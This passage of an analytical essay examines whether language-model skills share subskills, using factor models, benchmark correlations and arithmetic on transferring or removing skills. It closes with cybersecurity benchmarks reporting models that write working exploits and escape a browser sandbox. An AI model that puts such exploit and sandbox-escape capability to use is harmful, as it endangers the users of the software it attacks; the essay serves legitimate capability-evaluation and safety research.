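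*Skill Neologisms* (2026) reported a more encouraging result. A small model learned two kinds of logical argument from the Skill-Mix list, each through its own new vocabulary item, and could then use both in one text without having practised them together. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) examined this approach more closely, mainly with operations on strings of digits. One skill moves the first digit to the end, so 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, which turns that into 66747328. For each skill, researchers train a short block of numbers and place it before the input, leaving the model itself unchanged.

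Models usually performed each operation well alone, but when they had to apply two in a single step, average accuracy was at most 7.6 per cent. It was 88 to 100 per cent when they wrote down the intermediate result and applied the second operation separately. When the researchers repeated the *Skill Neologisms* procedure, the skills reached about 13 per cent accuracy in one order and 44 to 90 per cent in the other. Averaging over both orders would hide this difference.

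The result hardest to reconcile with any theory of interchangeable elements came from replacing blocks. The researchers trained each skill alongside particular partners, and the typical pair reached 98 per cent accuracy on one model. When they replaced the partners with separately learned blocks for the same operations, each at least 90 per cent accurate alone, accuracy fell to 12.7 per cent. On a second model it fell from 95.3 to 0.5 per cent. Two blocks can evidently score the same on a test of one operation without being the same element. However, these blocks were artificial additions to a finished model, and they did combine well with operations from the model's earlier training that they had been trained with. Skills that develop together in ordinary training may combine better.

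Liu, Sun and colleagues tracked models' performance on 91 tasks during ordinary training. Some of the tasks chain simple operations, such as turning "write" into "writing" and then into capitals. If a model performs the chain by using the parts, it should master the parts first. The combined task emerged no earlier than its parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one of its parts in 19, and before both in three. The choice of accuracy threshold could explain some of these reversals, but they would also occur if the model did not divide the task as its designers had. Liu and colleagues also predicted progress on a combined task much better when they used both simple tasks and other combined tasks than when they used simple tasks alone, another sign that combining has difficulties of its own.

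### How finely to divide

*Structuring Competency-Based Courses Through Skill Trees* (2025), a paper on course design, defines a skill as a range of actions that are "similar enough" to compare. A teacher can decide case by case what is similar enough, but in Thomson's model that decision can change the predicted correlations.

Dividing every element into the same number of parts leaves the correlations unchanged. If each of Thomson's 108 bonds became ten smaller ones, the overlaps and the sizes of the tests would all grow tenfold. Dividing only some of the elements can change the correlations. Suppose word problems require reading, tracking and calculation, while programming requires syntax, tracking and planning. The skills share one of three subskills, so the formula gives a correlation of 1 / √(3 × 3) = 0.33. A researcher who splits tracking into four operations, and leaves the rest whole,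 will count four shared subskills out of six and predict 0.67 for the same models. The formula assumes that all elements vary equally, so each of the four pieces should have counted for less than an undivided subskill.

If the units are too coarse, the theory loses its content. A single subskill called "reasoning" would belong to nearly every benchmark, which makes it Spearman's general factor under another name. Treating reasoning as one unit would also imply that any improvement in reasoning about boxes carries over to legal argument. If the units are too fine, tasks will share few of them. Counting subtracting apples and subtracting pears as separate subskills, for example, would leave no explanation for why scores on the two kinds of problem rise together.

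Counting a model's components can give a different number of subskills than counting their functions, so looking inside the model doesn't settle what counts as a subskill. Tang and colleagues compared how a model handles objects that are in a box from the start with how it handles objects that someone puts there later. At one stage the two processes use almost entirely different attention heads, the small units that move information between words, so counting heads gives two subskills. But when the researchers exchanged the heads' outputs, they found that the two sets do much the same job, so counting functions gives one.

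Correlations between benchmark scores cannot settle which subskills the benchmarks share, because different lists of subskills can fit the same correlations. Suppose three benchmarks use ten subskills each and every pair correlates at 0.3. All three might share the same three subskills, or each pair might share a different three. Both lists fit perfectly, but the proportion of each benchmark's subskills that neither of the others uses is 70 per cent in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. A researcher who draws up the list after seeing the scores can choose either, which is the circularity that Jensen objected to. A list fixed beforehand can be tested. If it says that two new benchmarks share eight of their ten subskills, and the scores of a varied set of models correlate at only 0.1, then either the list is wrong or the scores are not sums of equal, independent parts.

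## What benchmark correlations can and cannot show about shared subskills

If two skills share subskills, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Researchers find this pattern in almost every set of benchmarks, and it is usually stronger than in people. But models also differ in size, age and training, which can produce the same correlations.

### One strong factor

Ilić and Gignac compared their 591 models on 12 tests. Nine used questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and the other three tested arithmetic word problems, common sense and the reading of ambiguous sentences. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive and averaged 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had also expected four narrower factors (reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge) but found only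 one, which combined reading with knowledge.

The average correlation for people is 0.45 to 0.50, but part of the gap between models and people comes from measurement. Benchmarks often have hundreds of questions, and models don't get tired. Ilić and Gignac put the typical reliability (the share of the spread in scores that isn't random error) at 0.97 for their model benchmarks and 0.75 to 0.80 for human subtests in practice. Dividing the correlations by these reliabilities gives roughly 0.75 for models and 0.61 for people.

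The correlations are a poor guide to what the tests have in common. The lowest, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test, and correcting for unreliability raises it only to 0.44. Many models were probably guessing on these questions, since the average scores on the two sets were 33 and 31 per cent with four options per question. European history correlated at 0.95 with a mixture of global facts, marketing and computer security, but this is not good evidence that it shares more subskills with that mixture than the two mathematics sets share with each other.

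Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" because they can't tell whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. By achievement they mean expertise acquired in training, whereas a test of intelligence requires problems that are new to the test-taker. Gignac had argued earlier that the evidence for language models favours achievement. Krakauer cites Ilić and Gignac as having concluded this, but they don't go that far.

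Krakauer's own table covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but has scores for only 246 of the 546 combinations. Developers rarely report new models' scores on old benchmarks, and many of the newer benchmarks didn't exist when the early models came out. The component that accounts for 90 per cent of the variance comes from the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions).

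Two other studies from 2026, both with more models than Krakauer's, found much the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used 156 models and ten benchmarks. Its factor explained 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* covered 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Its method for filling in missing scores worked best when it described each model by two numbers, the first of which tracks general capability. Using only the scores that developers had reported, 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with that first number.

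Two numbers per model may be enough to predict its scores, but this doesn't mean that models have only two abilities. Shalizi's simulated people had 2,766 independent abilities, and one factor was enough to summarise their scores.

Very high percentages can also come from very few models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a component that explains 95 per cent of the variance across 23 cybersecurity tasks, but the data cover only ten models. The description suggests that each column of the table was a model and that the calculation compared columns. If so, the component mainly shows that tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the others, not that some models are better at everything.

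### Beneath the general factor

Correlations that remain after accounting for a general factor are more promising evidence of overlap because they involve particular pairs of tests. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single general factor and a correlation between MMLU and GSM8K that this factor did not explain. It attributes the correlation to MMLU's science and mathematics questions, which require some of the same ability as GSM8K. The overlap is probably real, but it is obvious, since both benchmarks contain mathematics problems.

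Larger sets of benchmarks are harder to interpret. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that five components accounted for about 97 per cent of the variance across 32 benchmarks. One component roughly combined mathematics and programming, but the components as a whole did not match clear-cut topics. There is also no reason to expect them to match subskills, since mixtures of the components can fit the scores equally well.

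In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 4,000 language models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. A statistical model with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. However, some of their more flexible statistical models still fitted well when they assigned the questions to benchmarks at random. Pairs of questions from different benchmarks also correlated more strongly than any of the statistical models predicted. Such pairs might share a subskill, or only a feature such as an answer format that some language models handle badly.

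Hardy and colleagues also found that models adapted to follow instructions in a chat format did better on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark and worse on the factor specific to a test of informal reasoning. Thomson's basic model doesn't allow this pattern, because it assumes that a bond that helps on one test never hurts on another. The adapted models differed in other ways too, so the format may not be the cause.

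*JE-IRT* (2025) disputes that a few numbers can describe a model. It uses answers to individual questions to place each model in a space with many dimensions, and finds that the differences between models spread fairly evenly across them. This result partly reflects how many dimensions the researchers allowed, because the models appeared to use more when more were available. Benchmark scores also average over many questions, which hides differences that show up on single questions.

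### Allowing for age and size

Newer models tend to score higher on every benchmark, which makes the scores correlate. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and kept only how far each model scored above or below the line. Release date alone accounted for 47 per cent of the variance in scores on GSM8K and 72 per cent on GPQA Diamond.

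The remaining differences were still positively correlated for all ten pairs of benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.71, and the leading component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Krakauer gives the average correlation before the correction as 0.82, which is also his average for a different set of eight benchmarks. A leading component with 90 per cent of the variance implies an average of about 0.87 for these five, so the correction probably lowered the average correlation by more than his figures suggest.

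Release date is a poor substitute for training compute. Anthropic released three versions of Claude 3 in March 2024, from the small Haiku to the flagship Opus. Krakauer's line predicts the same score for all three, so the differences between small and large models remain after the correction and keep the correlations high. He had parameter counts for only 13 of his 39 models, too few to correct for size as well.

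Kearns could correct for model size because he used 4,395 openly available models. He compared their scores on 19 short tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The correlations between tasks averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93, with the highest between two tasks that involve looking up attributes in a list. When he subtracted the score predicted from each model's number of parameters, the average fell to 0.48 and a few correlations became slightly negative. Size accounted for about 47 per cent of the variance in his leading factor, so it is an important cause, but this hardly supports his description of the factor as a proxy for size.

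Neither Krakauer's 0.71 nor Kearns's 0.48 measures the overlap in subskills between benchmarks. Models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text, so a common cause of scores on different benchmarks can remain after correcting for size. The correction can also remove the effect of real overlap, because larger models may score higher by having more of the subskills that several benchmarks share.

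Hardy and colleagues tried to allow for more of these differences at once by accounting for each model's size, its type of training and who had contributed it to the leaderboard. The general factor rose strongly and consistently with size, while most of the factors specific to one benchmark hardly changed. The exception was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, on which larger models did better than their general ability predicted. In a separate analysis, the contributor accounted for about 9 per cent of the variance in benchmark scores, compared with 4 per cent for the model's architecture. Contributors use different data and training methods, which are further possible common causes that parameter counts don't measure.

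### Signs of specialisation

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since early 2024 as developers have begun to specialise. These are his results for MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval in four periods:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Leading component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
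| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In the second period, most developers trained larger models on more data in much the same way. Krakauer attributes the later decline to new designs, specialised training in programming, and models that work through a problem at length before answering.

The samples are far too small to establish this. To see what chance alone would produce, Krakauer shuffled the scores within each benchmark 10,000 times. With seven models, the leading component of the shuffled scores exceeded 64 per cent about one time in twenty. The last period had only four models, and chance components tend to be even larger with so few, so its 64 per cent could easily come from unrelated scores. No second factor passed the shuffling test in any period with enough models to run it, and Krakauer describes the evidence for a second factor as only suggestive.

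The earlier fall from 92 to 80 per cent comes from comparing a set of eight models with a set of seven. Even if the fall is real, it does not necessarily mean that the models' skills have become more separate. When the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, the small remaining differences between their scores are largely error, which lowers the benchmark's correlations with others. Krakauer himself warns that such a benchmark is useless for factor analysis.

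He also removes the leading component from the five-benchmark table and correlates the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that models gain in some skills at the expense of others. Arithmetic alone would produce such a result. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average standardised score. Each model's five remainders must then add up to about zero, so a model above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. If the five remainders are equally variable, their correlations must average −0.25.

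The pairs that remain positively correlated are more informative. MATH correlates with GPQA Diamond at 0.59 and GSM8K with HumanEval at 0.53, so each pair may share subskills that the other benchmarks use less. But the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond is unstable. When Krakauer analysed the periods separately, it was 0.92 in the second and 0.13 in the third, with seven models in each.

### Mechanism, data or trend

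Krakauer connects these results to the dispute between Spearman and Thomson. He considers the general factor mechanistic if the correlations come from a mechanism that the models share, such as training to predict the next word or the transformer, the neural network design that nearly all language models use. He considers it statistical if the correlations come from shared training text or from later models being better. The mechanistic explanation would then correspond to Spearman's view and the statistical one to Thomson's.

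Thomson's theory doesn't fit the second of Krakauer's two categories. He explained correlations by the parts that tests share, which is as much a claim about mechanism as Spearman's. A trend over time is closer to Spearman's equation because a single variable, release date instead of *g*, raises every score. Krakauer's categories leave out the possibility of overlapping subskills.

If every model has the same design and draws on the same training text, neither the design nor the text can by itself explain why some models score higher than others. Correlations between benchmark scores depend on differences between models, such as how much of the text each has learned from. The shared text could still affect which scores rise together. If many web pages explain mathematics and physics side by side, models that learn from more of them will improve at both.

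Krakauer tries to decide between his two possibilities by checking whether the same benchmarks group together in different periods. He reasons that lasting groups would indicate something about how the models work, and finds that some last and others don't. But a group could also last because developers keep the same habits, such as collecting difficult mathematics and difficult science questions together, and the test can't distinguish this from shared subskills.

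### Correlation without overlap

A common cause can make two skills correlate strongly even if they share no subskills. Suppose each skill uses *n* subskills, with none in common, and its score is the sum of its subskill scores. More training makes a model slightly better at every subskill, so any two subskills have a weak correlation ρ across models.

If each subskill has a variance of 1, the variance of a skill's score is *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ. The first term comes from the subskills themselves and the second from the correlations between them. The covariance of the two scores is *n*²ρ, because every subskill of one skill has a correlation of ρ with every subskill of the other. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

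correlation = *n*ρ / (1 − ρ + *n*ρ)

With 100 subskills per skill and ρ = 0.05, this is 5 / 5.95 = 0.84. A correlation of 0.05 between two individual subskills would be hard to notice, but when a hundred subskills are added together, their individual variations largely cancel out while the effect of the common cause accumulates. Psychologists call this formula the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions.

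Now suppose that the two skills share a fraction *f* of their subskills. The correlation becomes

[*f*(1 − ρ) + *n*ρ] / (1 − ρ + *n*ρ)

The table gives the result for skills with 100 subskills each.

| Subskills shared | Independent subskills (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

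When subskills are independent, the correlation between two skills equals the proportion of subskills they share, as in Thomson's dice formula. If the correlation between different subskills, ρ, is 0.05, raising the overlap from zero to 50 per cent increases the correlation between the skills only from 0.84 to 0.92, a difference that unreliable scores could easily hide. A correlation of 0.75 could mean that the skills share three-quarters of their subskills if ρ is 0, half if ρ is 0.01, or none if ρ is just under 0.03.

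Tetrad differences don't help separate these cases. If two skills with *n*₁ and *n*₂ subskills share none of them, their correlation is the product of √[*n*₁ρ / (1 − ρ + *n*₁ρ)] and the same expression for *n*₂. These two numbers act as loadings on a general factor, so the tetrad differences are all zero. A skill with more subskills also has a higher loading, as a richer test does in Thomson's model.

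### Too much variation for independent subskills

The first column of the table applies only if subskills vary independently across models, which is unlikely because models differ so much. If there were 10,000 subskills, as in the earlier example with bonds, and each model had each of them with a probability of one half, the standard deviation of the share a model has would be only half a percentage point. The average standard deviation on Ilić and Gignac's tests was 20 percentage points, forty times as much.

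Spearman raised this objection in 1927, but it is harder to avoid with models because a benchmark score is the percentage of correct answers, whereas an IQ score is rescaled. If that percentage equals the share of a test's subskills that a model has, a standard deviation of 20 points would mean that each test requires only about six independent subskills (0.25 / 0.2² = 6.25), which is implausibly few for a history exam.

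Small differences in subskills could produce larger differences in scores if each question required many subskills. Suppose the average model has 95 per cent of the 10,000 subskills, and every question requires 20 of them. It would answer 0.95²⁰ = 36 per cent of questions correctly. But the share of subskills would vary between models by only about 0.2 percentage points, so scores would vary by about 1.6 percentage points, which is still much less than 20 percentage points.

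The subskills are therefore probably correlated. If a test uses 100 subskills, each of which a model has or lacks with equal probability, a standard deviation of 20 points requires an average correlation of about 0.15 between them. If subskills from different tests were correlated to the same degree, any two tests would correlate at about 0.95 even if they shared no subskills.

The average correlation that Ilić and Gignac observed was only 0.73. A common cause that affected all subskills equally would produce higher correlations than this, even if the tests shared no subskills. Presumably the causes are more selective, because developers include more text on some subjects than on others. Tests may still share many subskills, but we don't need to assume this to explain correlations of this size.

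### More informative comparisons

A better test for overlap would hold the common causes constant. A developer could train fifty models with the same design, number of parameters and amount of text, and vary only what the text is about. Differences in compute then couldn't make the scores rise together. If mathematics and programming scores still rose and fell together across the models, and history scores didn't move with them, shared subskills would be a much more plausible explanation.

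A researcher would need to select the text carefully, because a page about numerical programming can teach both mathematics and programming. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that could help, which scores ten million documents by how closely they resemble benchmark questions, then trains a classifier to extend the scores to a much larger collection. With separate scores for each benchmark, a researcher could vary the amount of mathematical text while keeping the amount of programming text the same. The extra mathematical text should replace text unrelated to either skill. If it replaced programming text, the programming benchmark score would tend to fall as the mathematics score rose, which could hide any overlap between the skills.

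Researchers can also reduce differences in how familiar models are with a type of test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gave models brief training on each benchmark before testing them. The models' rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, then agreed much more closely. Unequal preparation had apparently been hiding part of the correlation, so researchers need to correct for it as well as for common causes.

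Researchers can also train copies of one model on different data and correlate the gains instead of the final scores. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) reports many training runs of this kind on several starting models. All the training data was in English, but gains on the English, Chinese and Japanese versions of MMLU were strongly correlated. Similarity in meaning between the training data and a test hardly predicted the average gain, with a correlation of 0.11 that could be due to chance.

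Correlated gains are better evidence of overlap than correlated scores, because all the copies of a model start from the same point. But gains can still correlate because of a common cause other than overlap. For instance, a training run with badly chosen settings could damage a model's performance in all three languages, whether or not the model relies on the same subskills in each.

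## What overlap implies for training or removing one skill

If two skills share subskills, training or removing one skill should affect the other. The size of the effect depends on how much the skills share and on which subskills change. Thomson's model implies specific amounts, but these are derived from his assumptions, not measured in experiments.

### How much of a gain carries over

Suppose skill A uses *n*₁ subskills, skill B uses *n*₂, and a model's score on each skill is the sum of its levels on the relevant subskills. Training raises all of A's subskills by the same amount, *d*. A's score rises by *n*₁ × *d*. B gains only through the subskills it shares with A, so its score rises by the overlap times *d*. Dividing one gain by the other gives

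gain in B / gain in A = overlap / *n*₁

If each skill uses 300 subskills drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, two skills A and B should share 300 × 300 / 1,000 = 90 of them, with a standard deviation of about 7. If training adds one point to each of A's subskills, A gains 300 points and B gains 90, or 30 per cent as much.

When two skills use different numbers of bonds, the measured effect of training one on the other depends on the units of the scores. In Thomson's example with 108 bonds, the richest test uses 90, the narrowest uses 36, and they share 30. If training improves the 90 bonds evenly, the narrowest test gains 30/90, or 33 per cent, as many points as the richest. Benchmarks usually report percentages of the maximum score, and by that measure the narrowest test gains 30/36, or 83 per cent, as much, because each point is a larger share of its smaller maximum.

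Standard deviations give a third answer. If subskills are independent and each has variance *v*, the scores have standard deviations of √(*n*₁*v*) and √(*n*₂*v*). Dividing each gain by its own standard deviation gives

(overlap × *d* / √(*n*₂*v*)) / (*n*₁ × *d* / √(*n*₁*v*)) = overlap / √(*n*₁ × *n*₂)

This is the formula Thomson used for the correlation between two totals of dice. Scores on the narrow test therefore rise by 0.53 standard deviations for each standard deviation gained on the rich test, and 0.53 is also the correlation between the two tests. On these assumptions, the correlation between two skills predicts how much training one will help the other.

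The prediction assumes that training improves all of A's subskills equally, but there is no reason to expect this of real training. In the pool of 1,000, a developer who trained only the 210 subskills that A doesn't share with B would add 210 points to A and nothing to B. If the training improved only the 90 shared subskills, B would gain as much as A. The correlation between the skills before training is 0.30 in both cases. An experiment could therefore find no transfer even if the skills overlap considerably.

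The prediction also fails if any of the correlation comes from a common cause, such as more compute, because that part implies no transfer. For skills of equal size and even training, the correlation is an upper limit on transfer, measured in standard deviations.

Transfer from training can also be a poor guide to the damage from removal. Subskills that many skills use get a lot of practice in ordinary training, so they may already be well developed. Suppose a model's level is 0.9 out of 1 on the 90 subskills that A and B share, and 0.5 on the other 210 that each skill uses. Raising all of A's subskills to 1 would add 9 + 105 = 114 points to A but only 9 to B, or 8 per cent as much. Reducing them to zero instead would take away 81 of B's 186 points, or 44 per cent. A developer who judged by the weak transfer would greatly underestimate the harm to B from removing A.

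In Thomson's theory, improving skill A cannot make skill B worse, because bonds never lower a score. If training a language model in mathematics makes it worse at history, the cause must be something the theory leaves out, such as competition between the two skills for the same parameters.

### What a skill has to itself

A developer who wants to remove a dangerous skill needs to know how many of its subskills the harmless skills don't use. Suppose each of *m* other skills draws a fraction *p* of the pool at random. Any one of them misses a given subskill of A with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them miss it with probability

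exclusive share = (1 − *p*)^*m*

With a richness of 0.3, 210 of A's 300 subskills are unique to it if there is one other skill. About 50 are unique to A if there are five others, about 8 if there are ten, and probably none if there are twenty. Narrow skills overlap less, so if every skill uses only 50 of the 1,000 subskills, about 30 of A's 50 are still unique to it with ten others, and it takes about 76 others to reduce the number to one.

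A language model has far more than 76 skills, so under random sampling hardly any subskill would belong to one skill alone. The exclusive share is therefore useful only relative to a chosen list of skills to keep. Removing skill A while protecting five named skills may still damage a sixth that nobody tested.

Removing only A's exclusive subskills leaves the protected skills intact but weakens A only slightly. Removing more of A also damages some protected skills. A developer can limit this damage by starting with the subskills that the fewest protected skills use. The table shows the expected results for a richness of 0.3 and five protected skills.

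| Subskills of A that the developer removes | Loss to A | Loss to each protected skill |
|---|---|---|
| Those that no protected skill uses | 17% | 0% |
| Also those that one protected skill uses | 53% | 7% |
| Also those that two protected skills use | 84% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 30% |

Removing 53 per cent of A's subskills at random would reduce each protected skill by about 16 per cent, so choosing the subskills carefully cuts the damage by more than half. But choosing carefully requires a list of which subskills each skill uses, and nobody has one for a language model.

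### Four patterns of overlap

The next table compares random sampling with three other ways skills can overlap, using six skills each time. In the random pattern, each skill again draws 300 subskills from a pool of 1,000. In the common-core pattern, all six skills share the same 90 subskills, and each has 210 of its own. In the block pattern, three skills each draw 300 subskills from a pool of 400, and the other three each draw 300 from a separate pool of 400.

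In the last pattern, each skill is a prerequisite for the next. The first skill uses 50 subskills, and each later skill uses all the subskills of the one before it plus 50 more, so the final skill uses 300. The subskills are independent in all four patterns.

| Pattern | Correlation of A with the other five | Exclusive share of A | Loss to the others if all of A's subskills go |
|---|---|---|---|
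| Random overlap | 0.30 with each | 17% | 30% each |
| Common core | 0.30 with each | 70% | 30% each |
| Separate blocks | 0.75 with two, 0 with three | 6% | 75% for two, none for three |
| Prerequisites, A at the top | 0.41 to 0.91 | 17% | 100% each |
| Prerequisites, A at the bottom | 0.41 to 0.71 | 0% | 17% to 50% |

Random overlap and a common core give identical correlations, and training A's subskills evenly has the same effect on the other skills under both. But a developer could remove 70 per cent of A's subskills without affecting the other skills if all six share a common core, and only 17 per cent if they overlap at random. With a common core, the developer could also raise all six skills equally by training the 90 subskills they share.

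If skills are in separate blocks, removing one is safe for skills in other blocks but very harmful to those in the same block. For example, if exploiting software and writing software share a block, removing the first skill would badly damage the second, but not poetry, which is in another block. Thomson doubted that his own sub-pools were separate. He compared the mind's organisation to a community in which groups such as plumbers, Methodists, bachelors and smokers overlap.

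When some skills are prerequisites for others, transfer between two skills depends on which one is trained. Training the lowest skill raises the score on every higher skill by the same number of points. Training or removing only the 50 subskills that are new at the top doesn't affect the lower skills. The correlation between the top and bottom skills is 0.41 whichever one is trained, so we can't tell from it which skill depends on the other.

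A prerequisite can also be necessary for learning a skill, as Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) showed with small neural networks in *On the creation of narrow AI*. Each network received a string of zeros and ones and had to output whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even. Four simple tasks involved four positions each, and a composite task involved all sixteen. When the training data included the simple tasks as well as the composite one, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task, compared with none of 40 when it contained only the composite task.

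In a case like this, a developer could prevent a skill from developing by leaving its prerequisites out of the training data, but the model wouldn't learn those simpler skills either. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is in realistic tasks. It is also unclear whether the networks learned the composite task only by building on the simple ones. Networks with a single hidden layer have no second layer to combine the simple answers, yet 19 of 40 learned the composite task when trained on the full mixture.

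The same work shows that skills can be hard to separate even if their tasks have nothing in common. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of these problems that used different positions in the string. They then deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping one family's composite task recoverable with a little retraining. They could often partly recover the other family's composite task too, because the remaining neurons served both. The amount of entanglement varied with each network's random starting values. An exclusive share calculated from the tasks alone can therefore be 100 per cent even when a developer could safely delete only a much smaller share of the neurons.

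### When every subskill is necessary

A skill could be the sum of its subskills or, at the opposite extreme, could fail whenever any one of them fails. The second assumption is even stricter than process overlap theory.

Suppose skill A requires five subskills, and each works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A succeeds 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Skill B also requires five such subskills and shares two of them with A. Perfecting those two raises the success rate of both skills from 59 to 73 per cent (0.9³). If each skill's success rate were instead the average of its subskills' rates, the same training would raise it only from 90 to 94 per cent.

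Perfecting all five of A's subskills raises A's success rate from 59 to 100 per cent and B's from 59 to 73. B therefore gains 34 per cent as much as A, close to the 40 per cent (2/5) that the additive formula predicts. But if one of the subskills that only B uses works just 10 per cent of the time, perfecting the two shared subskills raises B's success rate only from 7 to 8 per cent. An experimenter could easily miss so small a gain and conclude that the skills share no subskills.

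Removing skill A is much easier if every subskill is necessary, because disabling a single subskill exclusive to A destroys it and leaves the other skills intact. In the example with ten other skills of richness 0.3, about eight of A's 300 subskills are exclusive. If skills are sums instead, removing all of these subskills can reduce A by no more than its exclusive share, which was 3 per cent. Even with twenty other skills, there is about one chance in five that A has at least one exclusive subskill. But a mistake does more damage when every subskill is necessary, because disabling one shared subskill ruins every skill that needs it.

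Real skills are probably somewhere between the two extremes, because a model may have more than one way to perform a step. If two subskills can each perform a step 90 per cent of the time and fail independently, the step works 99 per cent of the time with both and 90 per cent after a developer disables one. To remove a skill by breaking one step, the developer has to find and disable every way of performing that step.

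### What a correlation of 0.71 leaves open

Krakauer's five benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.71 after he allowed for release dates. Even if every pair correlated at exactly that level, a developer who wanted to remove one skill and keep the other four could be in any of the following situations. In the two cases with a common cause, each skill uses 100 subskills, and ρ is the correlation between different subskills.

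| Explanation of the correlation | Exclusive share against four skills | Transfer from even training |
|---|---|---|
| Random overlap, independent subskills | 0.7% | 71% |
| Half of the subskills shared at random, common cause with ρ = 0.007 | 6% | 50% |
| One core common to all five, independent subskills | 29% | 71% |
| No overlap, common cause with ρ = 0.024 | 100% | 0% |

If the overlap is random and the subskills are independent, each skill has a richness of 0.71 and an exclusive share of 0.29⁴, or 0.7 per cent. If the skills don't overlap, the exclusive share is 100 per cent, and removing one skill would not harm the others. The correlation alone gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

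The correlations between individual pairs of benchmarks provide some evidence against even sampling. GSM8K correlated at 0.90 with HumanEval, and MATH at 0.86 with GPQA Diamond, but GSM8K correlated at only 0.47 with GPQA Diamond. If all five benchmarks sampled one pool evenly, the product of the first two correlations, 0.77, should equal 0.47 times the correlation between HumanEval and MATH. That correlation would have to be above 1, which is impossible, although with 19 models chance could account for some of the discrepancy. The pattern suggests something more like blocks, but causes that affect some subjects more than others, such as a developer's choice of training text, could produce it without any overlap.

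### Finding, patching and exploiting software flaws

A developer might want a model that can find and patch security flaws but not exploit them. A security flaw is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use. Patching it means correcting the code, and exploiting it means using it to do something the program should not allow, such as running the attacker's own code. All three skills seem to require reading code and tracking the values of variables.

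As a hypothetical case, suppose each skill uses 100 subskills. All three share 50, finding and exploiting share another 20, and finding and patching share another 10. That leaves 30 subskills that only exploiting uses, perhaps including ways around a computer's memory protections. If the skills are sums, the developer has these options:

| Subskills removed | Loss to exploiting | Loss to finding | Loss to patching |
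|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 that only exploiting uses | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Those 30 and the 20 it shares only with finding | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| All 100 that exploiting uses | 100% | 70% | 50% |

Similarly, training that improved all of patching's subskills evenly would improve exploiting half as much as it improved patching, even if the training data contained no exploits.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report that nobody explicitly trained Mythos Preview to attack software. Anthropic released the model only to selected partners because of its skill at this. They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. Shared subskills would explain this, but so would a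 common cause that improved separate subskills together.

An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, is better evidence about how the subskills combine. Carlini and colleagues had described it as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. It turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Opus 4.6's results are hard to explain if subskills simply add up. If exploiting used 100 subskills and shared 70 of them with finding, a model that was good at finding should have been at least mediocre at exploiting. The results make more sense if some of the other 30 are indispensable, though the scoring also contributes, because an exploit that almost works counts as a failure.

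The ExploitBench benchmark divides exploiting into 16 capabilities in five ascending tiers. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the results on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards controlling the browser's memory, and only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the sandbox, a barrier that contains the damage from such flaws. The designers built some of this order into the benchmark, since nobody can exploit a flaw without triggering it. Still, models evidently can have the lower capabilities without the higher ones. If finding and patching flaws need only the lower capabilities, a developer could in principle remove the higher ones and keep the model's ability to find and patch flaws.

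*BountyBench* (2025) tested how well AI agents, which are models equipped with tools, patch and exploit software flaws. Three coding agents patched 87.5 to 90 per cent of flaws but exploited only 32.5 to 57.5 per cent. Another group of agents did about equally well at both, patching 35 to 60 per cent and exploiting 37.5 to 67.5 per cent. *BountyBench* notes that the coding agents' tools do not necessarily help with writing exploits. The coding agents' gap may therefore come partly from their tools and overstate how easily the two skills separate. Removing subskills from a model would not reproduce the part that comes from tools.

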